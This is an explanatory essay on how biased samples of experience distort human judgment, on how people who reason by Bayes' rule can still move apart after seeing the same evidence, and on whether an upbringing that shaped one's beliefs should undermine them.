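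Researchers can test this by recording what each person saw. If the error is already in the sample, the person's reasoning did not create it. In one experiment that Fiedler and colleagues describe, participants read a few randomly drawn traits describing a stranger and rated how likeable the stranger was. Their ratings closely followed the traits they happened to get, even when those traits misrepresented the set they were drawn from. Participants gave more weight to the more informative traits, such as rare ones, rather than simply averaging them all.

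### The restaurant that gets no second chance

People tend to go back to what they liked and avoid what they did not. In *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (2005), Jerker Denrell showed that this can make opinions of other people too negative. A mistaken good first impression may be corrected at later meetings, but a mistaken bad one often stays because the people don't meet again.

Suppose each visit to a restaurant is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, so its true quality is 0. Diners return once, but only if their first visit was good, and they rate the restaurant by the average of their visits. Half have a bad first visit and rate it −1. A quarter have a good visit and then a bad one, and rate it 0. The last quarter have two good visits and rate it +1. The average rating is −0.25, although every diner summarised their own visits correctly. If everyone had gone twice, the average would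 have been 0.

Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. *Information sampling, judgment and the environment* (Le Mens, Denrell and colleagues, 2019) shows that popularity can weaken the effect. Suppose friends bring half of the disappointed diners back. Some of those second visits go well, and the average rating rises to −0.125. A popular restaurant can therefore get better ratings than an equally good unpopular one. The reverse happens if popularity mostly brings back people who already liked the place, because their ratings can fall while few disappointed diners return and revise theirs.

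Le Mens and colleagues studied guests in the loyalty scheme of a chain with more than 4,500 hotels. A hotel's popularity made guests more likely to return mainly if they had been dissatisfied, a pattern that should favour popular hotels.

*Rational learning and information sampling* (2011), by Le Mens and Denrell, proves that biased judgments can arise even in people who process their information perfectly and know how they got it. Suppose half of all restaurants are good and serve a good meal two times out of three, while the other half are bad and do so one time in three. If a diner who knows this has a bad first meal at a new restaurant, she correctly puts the chance that it is a good one at 33% and doesn't go back. If the first meal is good, she puts the chance at 67% and goes once more. A second good meal raises the chance to 80%, and a bad second meal lowers it to 50%.

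Across many such diners and restaurants, half of the diners conclude that the place is probably bad, and only 28% that it is probably good. The probabilities they give for the place being good still average exactly 50%, so nobody has made a mistake. But a poll of their opinions would make restaurants look worse than they are.

The experimental evidence is more mixed than the arithmetic. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had people draw balls from two bags with the same mix of colours, three balls of one colour for every one of the other. In the first 16 draws, people saw 12 balls from one bag and four from the other. Afterwards they falsely believed, on average, that the more common colour was 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to come from the bag they had seen more of. They then chose freely between the bags 84 times.

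In the first experiment, with 300 people, one colour earned points and the other earned nothing, and the false belief faded. In the second, with 301 people, one colour lost points. The belief faded when losses were common, but when they were rare it fell only from about 9 points to 7. People who rarely lose have little reason to try the other bag. Vanlooy and colleagues had also expected the belief to survive in the first experiment when gains were common. Avoidance can therefore preserve a false belief, but it doesn't always.

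### Causes of death

The sampling account most directly challenges the availability bias, which is judging by what comes easily to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often first or third in English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words like "ask", where K comes third. However, by the word count Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common in third place, and they took all five letters from those eight. Someone who had learned from reading that consonants are more common in first place than in third would have been right about most of them.

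Another study in the same paper is harder to explain this way. People listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 out of 99 people chose the one with the famous names. Everyone had heard the whole list, so the error did not come from the sample.

Outside the laboratory, researchers do not know what each person has heard. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans to compare causes of death. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students in the study thought strokes killed more. On average, the students thought car accidents killed about 350 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4. The researchers also read 184 days of a local newspaper. It reported homicides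 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it mentioned no deaths from diabetes. Many textbooks have since taught that newspapers distort people's ideas of what is likely to kill them.

Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed these data with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media over-reported dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and murder, but only the Americans of 1978 overestimated dramatic deaths compared with less dramatic ones. Across the three studies, the number of deaths people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances predicted their estimates, but media coverage did not. The recalled deaths also matched the true ranking of causes more closely than media coverage did.

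The three studies had only 204 participants in total, and Pachur worked on both of the later ones. One of these, *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), also found that another explanation fitted people's answers almost as well. On that explanation, people have a roughly accurate sense of how common each cause is, but their estimates drift towards the middle, so rare causes seem more common than they are. Pachur adds that the media may still affect how much people fear a risk. Even so, the results cast doubt on the textbook claim and suggest that people don't treat everything they can remember as equally good evidence.

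### Judging the public by one's friends

In 1977 Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed estimated that about 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated that about 33% would. The tendency to overestimate how many people share one's choices is called the false consensus effect.

Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person's own choice is evidence of what others would do. By the rule of succession, a student who agreed to a request, and doesn't know what anyone else chose, should estimate that (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, would agree. A student who refused should estimate 33%. The students' actual estimates were close to these figures. But in 1994 Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found that people still relied too much on their own answers even after learning how others had answered,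 so part of the effect seems to be a mistake.

People know their friends' choices as well as their own. Mirta Galesic, Henrik Olsson and Jörg Rieskamp proposed that people estimate things about the public by recalling people they know, which is called social sampling. Suppose 40% of a town's adults smoke, and everyone has the same number of friends. If 70% of smokers' friends smoke, then 20% of non-smokers' friends must smoke, because each friendship between a smoker and a non-smoker counts once for each group. If people count their friends correctly and judge the town by them, a smoker will estimate the town's smoking rate at 70% and a non-smoker at 20%. Both overestimate how many people are like them, even if they have no wish to feel normal.

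Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people how their friends will vote predicts elections better than asking people how they themselves will vote. If people were just projecting their own views onto their friends, their answers about friends would not improve the predictions.

### Hearing it again

Repetition makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. In 2010 Alice Dechêne and her colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation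 truer than new ones.

The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to take in, and people treat this ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable, because people generally hear true statements more often than any particular false one, but it misleads them when someone keeps repeating a falsehood.

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who know the correct answer. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and her colleagues showed people the statement that "sari" is the name of the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People who knew that the skirt is a kilt still rated the statement as truer if they had seen it before. They had the right information and did not use it, so a slanted sample of information is only part of the reason that exposure can mislead people. In 2020 Nadia Brashier and her colleagues found that repetition did not have this effect if people judged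 whether such statements were true when first reading them.

### When experience teaches good judgment

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments from wicked ones. In a kind environment, people learn from cases like the ones they will later judge, and they get accurate feedback on each judgment. A tennis player, for example, sees where every serve lands. In a wicked environment, feedback is missing or misleading. Hogarth's best-known example is a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

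People who never return to a restaurant after a bad meal are also in a wicked environment, as are employers who never learn how rejected applicants would have done. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that the hot stove effect depends partly on whether people find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, while Kahneman had seen confident professionals make predictions that were barely better than chance. In a 2009 joint paper subtitled "A Failure to Disagree", they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The first is that the environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues to what will happen. The second is that the expert must have had an adequate chance to learn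 those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

Chess players and experienced nurses work with stable patterns and get enough feedback to learn them. Stock pickers have few stable patterns to learn from prices. Radiologists often lack feedback, Kahneman later wrote, because they hear little about the illnesses they missed, whereas anaesthetists soon see the effects of what they do. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, since people can become confident even when feedback is missing or misleading.

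### Correcting for a known slant

One objection to the sampling account is that people are still biased if they fail to correct for how their evidence was selected. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence depends on how it reached a person, so someone who knows that newspapers cover murders more than strokes, or that their friends resemble them, and doesn't allow for this is departing from Bayes' rule.

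Fiedler uses the term metacognitive myopia for people's tendency to pay close attention to information but too little attention to where it came from. In 1980 Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a prison guard, who was humane in one version and brutal in the other. The interview affected their opinion of prison guards in general, and it made little difference whether the researchers had described the guard as typical or highly unusual.

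Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, played recordings to people who were choosing a new flatmate. One applicant, B, had three good points and three bad ones, and another, D, had six good and two bad. Some recordings repeated points in different words, so that people heard seven good remarks and three bad ones about B, and six good and four bad about D. Without the repetitions, people rated B at 46 out of 100 and D at 60. With them, people rated B at 56 and D at 55. Telling people not to count repetitions did not help, and that group rated B at 60.

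In that experiment, different flatmates made the repeated remarks, which might have sounded like several people agreeing. But the bias was just as strong in a second experiment, where one speaker repeated himself.

Even people who try to correct for a slant in what they have seen may not know how much to correct. Readers who know that a newspaper over-reports murder may still not know whether to halve their estimate or divide it by ten. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained to one group of students that news coverage and memorable cases distort judgments about causes of death, and asked them to avoid these influences. These students did no better than others.

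A recent experiment suggests that people may notice a bias without removing it. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, sources marked as 50% reliable, no better than a coin toss, influenced people's decisions. Participants could report this influence, and reported more when more of these sources agreed with their choice.

People do better when they know who is slanting the evidence and in which direction. In their third experiment, Fiedler and colleagues told some participants why particular flatmates might want to promote or block an applicant. For example, one flatmate wanted applicant B to move in because B could help with his coursework. Knowing these motives cut the effect of repetition on the ratings by about two-thirds. But these participants still remembered repeated remarks at about twice the rate of unrepeated ones, so the bias might return in later judgments.

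Pachur's results are also hard to reconcile with general short-sightedness, because people seem to have discounted the news when estimating causes of death. Pachur suggests that people may correct for a slant in what they have seen when they can clearly trace where a memory came from. It is easier to distinguish a murder on television from a death in the family than to remember which flatmate said what.

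## Can reasonable people move apart after seeing the same evidence?

If a remark's value as evidence depends on who made it, two people who trust different sources can hear the same remark and draw opposite conclusions. This seems to conflict with an old idea in statistics, that people who reason well and share their evidence will end up agreeing.

### Why shared evidence usually brings agreement

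David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known version of this idea in 1962. If two people follow Bayes' rule and keep receiving the same evidence forever, then under certain conditions each can be sure that their opinions will become almost identical.

Edwards's bags of poker chips show how the same evidence can bring people with opposite views to agree. One bag is 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Suppose one person is 99% sure that the experimenter is holding the mostly red bag, and another thinks there is only a 1% chance of it. The experimenter draws 30 chips, and 21 are red. The nine blue chips cancel nine red ones, which leaves 12 red chips and a likelihood ratio of (7/3)¹², or about 26,000, in favor of the mostly red bag. The doubter's odds rise from 1:99 to about 263:1, a probability of 99.6%. The other person is now practically certain, so the two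 agree.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, examine the conditions of a theorem about when shared evidence brings people to agree. The evidence must eventually settle every question on which the two people might differ. Neither person can have completely ruled out something the other thinks possible, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. People who start at 99% and 1% can therefore come to agree, while people who start at zero and one in a million may not. Nielsen and Stewart point out that Bayes' rule doesn't require people to meet this second condition. Even when they do, the theorem shows only that each person will be certain, given their own starting beliefs, that the two will come to agree.

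### One source and two opinions of it

The condition that evidence must settle every question fails in an ordinary case. Ruth and Sam each think a claim, H, is 50% likely. A source says that H is true. The source is either truthful and right 90% of the time, or slanted and wrong 90% of the time. Ruth thinks the source is 80% likely to be truthful, and Sam thinks it is 20% likely.

For Ruth, the probability that the source would say this if H is true is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. If H is false, it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.26. Her prior odds were even, so she now gives H a probability of 74%. Sam's two figures are reversed, so he ends at 26%. Ruth and Sam agreed about H before they heard the same statement, and they now disagree although neither has made a mistake.

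Hearing more from the source will not settle Ruth and Sam's disagreement. Suppose it issues hundreds of separate reports, and nine in ten say that H is true. Then either H is true and the source is truthful, or H is false and the source is slanted. Ruth initially gave the first explanation a 40% chance and the second a 10% chance, so she is now 80% sure of H. Sam initially gave them 10% and 40%, so he is now 20% sure. Further reports will fit both explanations equally well, so Ruth and Sam will stay 60 points apart.

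Sam moves away from what the source says only because he thinks it is usually wrong. If he thought an untruthful source was right half the time, the source's statement would raise his belief in H slightly, to 58%.

### Two doctors and a cholesterol test

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out more generally when the same evidence can reasonably move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. In their main example, Dr A thinks a patient probably has Disease 1, and Dr B thinks the patient probably has Disease 2. A test shows high cholesterol, and each doctor becomes more confident in their own diagnosis.

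This makes sense if high cholesterol is a sign of Disease 1 in people with low blood sugar and of Disease 2 in people with high blood sugar. Even if the doctors agree about this, the same result supports a different disease for each of them if Dr A expects the patient's blood sugar to be low and Dr B expects it to be high. Blood sugar plays the same role here as the source's honesty did for Ruth and Sam.

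Jern and colleagues considered people who agree on which factors affect which, and how strongly, but disagree about how probable the underlying factors are. If those factors affect the evidence only by making the hypothesis more or less likely, any two of these people must move in the same direction. For instance, a family history of Disease 1 might make that disease more likely but have no other effect on cholesterol. Doctors who disagree about the family history will then still agree on which disease the test favours. People can move in opposite directions only when some factor, like blood sugar, affects the evidence in some other way.

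Many psychologists had assumed that two opponents who see the same evidence can reasonably move towards each other from opposite sides, but can never reasonably move apart. Jern and colleagues showed that both require the same kind of additional factor, so where one is possible the other is too. They also simulated situations that include such a factor, choosing the probabilities at random, and people moved apart in 5% to 12% of them.

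Jern and colleagues then tested whether real people respond to such situations as Bayes' rule requires. Participants had to diagnose a patient who had one of four invented diseases, two in class X and two in class Y. Suppose a doctor thinks the two X diseases have chances of 5% and 30%, and the two Y diseases 40% and 25%. One test points to the 5% disease and another to the 40% disease. At least one test must be wrong, and it is more likely to be the one that points to the rarer disease. If each test is right 70% of the time, the doctor's confidence in class Y should rise from 65% to 82%, even though one test pointed to each class. A doctor who started with the X and Y percentages swapped should become 82% confident in class X after seeing the same results.

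In the experiment, 417 people saw a chart of how common each disease had been, and then two conflicting test results. Depending on the results, they should have become more certain of the disease's class, less certain, or neither. Some first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate. In this group, 43% of those who should have become more certain did, compared with 22% of those whose results cancelled out. Of those who should have become less certain, 63% did, compared with 39% of those whose results cancelled out.

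People tended to move in the right direction, but many did not. Among those who did not have to choose between the tests, the most common reaction to results that should have made them more certain was to become less certain. Jern and colleagues describe these findings as qualified support for their account.

### Disagreeing about several issues at once

Some kinds of divergence are impossible for people who follow Bayes' rule. Suppose two people disagree only about one quantity, such as how much a tax cut would raise growth, and agree on how probable the evidence would be for each possible value. In 2013 Sandeep Baliga, Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proved that shared evidence cannot shift the whole probability distribution of the person with the lower estimate down and that of the person with the higher estimate up. This is because the first shift would require evidence that favours the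 lowest value over the highest, and the second would require the opposite.

But political disagreements usually cover several issues. Danenberg (2026) shows in *Bayesian Polarization* that people who disagree about several issues can move apart on all of them after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a liberal and a conservative are each unsure which economic policy and which immigration policy would work best. The liberal thinks there is a 37.5% chance that the liberal policy is best on both issues, a 12.5% chance that the conservative policy is best on both, and a 25% chance of each of the two mixed combinations. The liberal therefore thinks the liberal policy is 62.5% likely to be best on each issue. The conservative has the same figures with the two sides' policies swapped.

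Now both learn that the same side is right about both issues. This rules out the mixtures and favours neither side. The liberal's odds are now 37.5 to 12.5, or 3 to 1, so the liberal thinks the liberal policy is 75% likely to be best on each issue. The conservative is now 75% sure that the conservative policy is best on each. The gap between them on each issue has grown from 25 points to 50.

They have not moved apart on everything, because both now think it less likely that the conservative policy is best on at least one issue. The conservative's probability fell from 87.5% to 75%, and the liberal's fell from 62.5% to 25%. Danenberg proves that there is always some limit of this kind. The results for two issues with two options each are as follows.

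| Beliefs that move apart | After one piece of shared evidence | After endless shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy is best on each issue | Possible | Possible |
| The same, and whether the conservative policy is best on both | Possible | Impossible |
| All of these, and whether the conservative policy is best on at least one | Impossible | Impossible |

In this simple case, learning that the issues go together is essentially the only information that can keep people apart on both issues permanently. Danenberg suggests that Americans may have polarized partly because they came to see certain positions as belonging together. But this explanation works only if people learn that the right answers go together. A voter who notices that each party now holds a matching set of positions has learned something about the parties, but not necessarily about which policies work.

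### Looking for flaws in the other side's studies

None of these models lets people predict which way their own opinions will move. Before the source speaks, Ruth knows that she will go to 74% if it affirms H and to 26% if it denies H. She thinks these are equally likely, so her expected future opinion is 50%, the same as her present one. The two are equal for anyone who follows Bayes' rule in the ordinary way, so a person who expects the evidence to make them more confident should be more confident already.

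The MIT philosopher Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that people break this rule all the time and can be reasonable in doing so. For example, he could predict which way reading a book on his shelf would shift his view of the economy. Someone who spends an hour online looking up a new pain can expect to end up more worried.

Dorst builds on a 2008 argument by the philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the Thomas Kelly who studied the flood prophecy). People have limited time, so it makes sense to look hardest at the studies that surprise them. If two opponents receive the same pair of studies, each will examine the unwelcome one and find its flaws. They end up with different evidence because each knows the weaknesses of a different study. Kelly thought this excuses them only if they do not realise they have been selective. Someone who knows they searched only one study should not be impressed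 to find flaws only there, just as someone fishing with a wide-meshed net should not be impressed to catch only big fish.

Dorst thinks selective scrutiny can be reasonable even for people who know they are doing it, because a failed search is hard to interpret. In his example, Haley has a few seconds to decide whether a string of letters and gaps, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make a word. She sees a string that can be completed if a fair coin lands heads, and one that cannot if it lands tails. If there is a word, she has a 50% chance of finding it.

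On the ordinary calculation, finding a word makes Haley certain of heads, and not finding one lowers her confidence in heads to one in three. She finds a word a quarter of the time, so her average confidence after searching is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, or 50%. Dorst argues that when she misses a word, the string will look like a word and her confidence should be two in three, while when there is no word it should be one in three. She cannot be sure which of these situations she is in. On this view, her average confidence is ¼ × 1 + ¼ × ⅔ + ½ × ⅓, or about 58%, even though she knows the coin is fair. She can still expect each search to make her opinion more accurate.

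Looking for a flaw in a study is like looking for a word, in that someone who finds one knows what to think, but someone who doesn't is left wondering whether they missed it. People are also better at finding flaws in arguments against their own views, so they often learn most by examining those arguments. In Dorst's simulations, two groups started undecided and always examined whichever study they expected to improve their accuracy most. The groups drifted apart when each was better at spotting flaws in studies on a different side.

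Dorst also tested the word puzzle online, on 250 people according to *Rational polarization*, Dizikes's article for MIT's news office. Some participants saw a string that could be completed if the coin landed heads, and others saw one if it landed tails. The first group then gave heads an average probability of 57.7%, and the second 36.3%. Other participants drew marbles from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but never hard to interpret, and they moved apart much less. This suggests that under-reacting to weak evidence was not the only reason people moved apart in the word puzzle, but it does not show that Haley ought to be 58% confident in heads.

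*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Haley should not. According to the post, the only uncertainty is in her prior beliefs about the strings she might see. If she can sense that a string looks like a word, that feeling is itself an observation. She can ask how often she would have it with and without a word and apply Bayes' rule, which brings her average back to 50%. In Dorst's version, the right opinion depends on whether a word exists, which she does not know. The post accepts that people's opinions drift predictably but treats this as a sign of imperfect reasoning. Dorst replies that people can respond to things they cannot be sure of, much as someone can be humble without knowing it.

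A commenter on the post proposed a bet that would cost Haley money. Someone buys a ticket from her for 50 cents that pays a dollar on heads, and agrees to buy a tails ticket after her search for 42 cents, the price she can expect to charge by then. The two tickets cost 92 cents together and always pay a dollar. But Haley need not agree in advance to the second sale, because at the start she values a tails ticket at 50 cents, even one she will sell later. Dorst proves that no bets fixed in advance can exploit a single search of this kind. The commenter's bet still raises the awkward question of why she should trust later opinions that she expects to be too high on average.

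Dorst's argument needs another assumption to cover many searches. If people expected every step to improve their accuracy about everything, they could not predict that they would end up far from where they started. He therefore assumes that they can forget details, such as the exact letters they saw, as long as each step improves their accuracy on the question they care about. He accepts that some readers will refuse to call the result rational. He also grants that, although each step is sensible on his account, someone choosing a policy for life would expect to be more accurate by not scrutinising selectively.

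### Yes-or-no beliefs and short lists

*Belief polarization in a complex world* (Haghtalab, Jackson and Procaccia, 2021) models people as learning the way a machine learning program does, by looking for the rule that best fits their past data, instead of assuming that they follow Bayes' rule. It describes two ways in which people who learn like this could disagree despite having almost the same information.

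People who have had different experiences can still disagree after sharing evidence if they have to settle on yes-or-no beliefs. Suppose a drug always helped a certain kind of patient in Dr Rao's experience and never did in Dr Lind's. They swap records until 51% of the cases each has seen are their own and 49% are the other's. Each then adopts the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on those cases. Dr Rao has seen the drug work 51% of the time, so her best rule is that it works. Dr Lind has seen it work 49% of the time, so his best rule is that it doesn't. They disagree as completely as they did before sharing anything. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that this can happen however slightly each person's own cases outnumber the other's.

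More evidence makes disagreement more likely. If each doctor has seen about 100 cases, chance will give each of them a majority opposite to the expected one about 42% of the time. With 10,000 cases each, this happens only about 2% of the time, so the doctors will almost certainly disagree.

The result depends on the doctors having to say yes or no. If they could instead say how often the drug works, one would say 51% and the other 49%, and they would hardly disagree. Haghtalab and colleagues acknowledge this limit, though they think people find probabilities hard to handle. Even people who can handle them often face a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vaccinate a child, and two parents who nearly agree about the odds may decide differently.

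In the other model, everyone's data come from the same source and there is a right answer, but it is too complicated to remember. Suppose half of all used cars are sound, and each of the others has one of ten equally common faults. A buyer who remembered all ten would judge every car correctly, but she can remember only seven. Her best rule is to watch for the seven she has seen most often, so she misjudges 15% of cars. Another buyer does the same with his own sample from the same market. Because the faults are equally common, which seven appear most often in each sample depends on chance. If the two lists are unrelated, the buyers will disagree about 21% of cars on average, although their rules are equally good.

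Seeing more cars would not help, because some faults will be slightly ahead by chance even in a sample of a million. In the example Haghtalab and colleagues use for their proof, two people have at least a one in four chance of disagreeing about more than a sixth of cases, however much data they have.

This kind of disagreement is easier to resolve than the doctors' kind. If someone showed both buyers slightly more cars with seven particular faults, both would learn those seven. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that some small slant like this will always work, given enough data. But whoever chooses the slant has to know how people simplify, and both buyers would still misjudge 15% of cars, though they would now misjudge the same ones.

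### One dataset, many research teams

Researchers face the buyers' problem when they decide which variables to include in an analysis. For example, Haghtalab and colleagues mention that a standard method for selecting variables chose very different ones when it was run on different random parts of the American Housing Survey data.

Human analysts also reach different conclusions. In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn, Eric Uhlmann and their colleagues gave 29 research teams the same records of football players and asked whether referees were more likely to send off players with dark skin than players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to nearly three times the odds. The teams used 21 different combinations of other variables, such as a player's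 position or league. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in their estimates.

In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans and nine hypotheses to test. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On average across the hypotheses, about one team in five disagreed with the majority's conclusion.

Political opinions may matter more when the subject is political. In a project led by Nate Breznau, more than 70 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes, and their 1,253 estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. Breznau and colleagues found in 2022 that the researchers' expertise and expectations explained little of this variation. George Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the data in 2024 and reported that teams in favour of immigration tended to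 find more positive effects and teams against it more negative ones. Other researchers in the project gave lower marks to the methods of teams with strong views on either side.

These studies are good evidence that careful people can get different answers from the same data, because there are many reasonable ways to analyze it. They are weaker evidence that the researchers' choices were all equally good. The immigration results suggest that some researchers' choices were related to what they hoped to find.

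### Learning whom to trust

Ruth and Sam disagree because they cannot check the source, and they would soon agree about it if they could. Suppose that before the source mentions H, it makes two statements on other subjects, and Ruth and Sam verify that both are correct. Each correct statement is nine times as probable from a truthful source as from a slanted one, so Sam's odds that the source is truthful rise from 1:4 to about 20:1. When the source then says that H is true, Sam's probability for H rises to 86% and Ruth's to 90%.

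Some evidence suggests that partisans learn this way. *Facts Over Partisanship* (2025) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly received messages from sources on their own political side or the other, and then found out which sources were reliable. At first, people relied more on their own side's sources, especially if they strongly disliked the other party. With experience this bias shrank or reversed, and supporters of both parties came to rely on whichever sources had been accurate.

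According to *Facts Over Partisanship*, people learned just as well from political messages as from neutral ones, and paying them for accuracy made no difference. The researchers take this to mean that participants already wanted to be right. They learned less well when it was harder to tell how reliable a source was, as it usually is in politics, where few claims are settled quickly and without dispute.

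### Could be rational, or is rational?

A model in which good reasoners move apart shows only that real people who moved apart might have reasoned well. To find out whether they did, researchers have to check whether those people held the model's assumptions.

In one explanation that Jern and colleagues offer for the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues, a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. She also assumes that studies are reliable when most experts are right and could go either way when most experts are wrong. Under these assumptions, seeing two conflicting studies raises her confidence to 88% and lowers that of an opponent with the opposite views from 20% to 12%.

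But Lord and colleagues had chosen students who thought that the research supported their own side. If the supporter instead thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts agree with her, the same model lowers her confidence to 69% and raises the opponent's to 31%, so the model predicts that the students would move closer together. Jern and colleagues have another explanation that avoids this problem, in which each student dismisses the less expected study as a fluke. They claim only that their explanations are possible. Later experiments that measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence rarely found that they moved apart, so there may also be little to explain.

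Some ways of updating beliefs are unreasonable on any assumptions. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. If a result would strengthen a belief, not getting that result must weaken the belief at least slightly. So asking what someone would have concluded if a study had come out the other way is a better test than asking whether their actual conclusion can be defended.

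Dorst applies his argument to real politics, but in an essay for Phenomenal World he wrote that he could not show that people's actual habits of reasoning are rational, only that they could be.

Bayes' rule also takes people's starting points as given. Sam's 26% is well founded if he distrusts the source because he has often caught it lying. If he distrusts it only because his friends do, and they have never checked it either, his arithmetic is still correct but his starting point is poor.

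## Should it worry you that another upbringing would have given you other beliefs?

Like Sam, many people get their starting points from those around them. In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that the causes that make a man a member of the Church of England in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Mill complained that such a man trusts his own sect and class to be right, and is never troubled that he ended up among them by accident. The German and Chinese studies described earlier suggest that political beliefs also depend partly on where and when a person grows up.

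The philosopher G. A. Cohen turned this worry into an argument in his lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. Cohen grew up in a communist home in Montreal and kept his belief in equality all his life. He imagined identical twins raised apart, one a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet at 20, each has already heard the other's arguments and can answer them. Then they realise that if they had swapped homes, they would almost certainly have swapped religions. Cohen thought this should make it harder for either to stay as sure as before. Meeting a Jewish triplet would call their shared Christianity into question, and meeting an atheist quadruplet would do the same for their belief in God. The argument also applies to people without a twin, because they can imagine one.

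Put more formally, the argument runs:

1. It is irrational to hold a belief instead of a rival one while knowing that one has no good reason to prefer it.
2. People have no good reason to prefer their belief unless they can justifiably think that their grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival one.
3. Many people who still believe what they grew up believing can see, on reflection, that their grounds are no better than those of people who grew up believing something else.
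4. So these people are irrational to hold those beliefs.

Cohen accepted that people can have reasons for such beliefs. The Presbyterian twin may have thought hard about her faith, but her upbringing explains why she is a Presbyterian and not a Catholic. He was unsure whether the argument was sound, because people rarely think of themselves as irrational for keeping the religion or politics of their childhood. A critic in the New Left Review found the charge of irrationality strained, since few people would give up a belief because an opposing case they have not heard might be just as strong.

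### Oxford or Harvard

Cohen used an example from his own profession to argue that the worry extends beyond religion and politics to technical subjects. According to Katia Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), he chose in 1961 to study philosophy at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he came to accept the distinction between analytic sentences, which are true because of what their words mean, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the examples "Ophthalmologists are doctors" (analytic) and "Ophthalmologists are rich" (synthetic).

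The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that this distinction was real. Cohen later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept it and those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound. Where someone studied is an irrelevant influence here, meaning a cause of belief that has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

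The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a person in Cohen's position need not worry. Either his reasons are good or they are not, and if they are, he was lucky to go to the university that taught them to him. Vavova points out that this would let people ignore even the clearest signs of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should doubt it, although hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. (The capital is Augusta.)

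### What a cause can reveal

Every belief has causes, and some causes are also good reasons. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives an example: if you believe a friend's baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen, the memory both causes and justifies your belief. White thinks that learning the cause of a belief matters only if it shows that the belief is unreliable, and that in Cohen's case the real sign of trouble is that capable people disagree.

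To test this, White imagined that Harvard had no graduate students, so nobody had taken the path Cohen turned down. White grants that Cohen should still worry if he has good reason to think such students would have rejected the distinction. But they would have rejected it because able professors had made a strong case against it, so the worry is still about disagreement. On this view, Mill's Churchman should worry because thoughtful Buddhists exist, and he would have just as much reason to worry if he had joined the church as an adult.

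Vavova replies that disagreement can't be the whole problem. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but a citizen who found out would still have reason to doubt her beliefs. Vavova treats disagreement and irrelevant influences as two kinds of evidence that a person has made a mistake.

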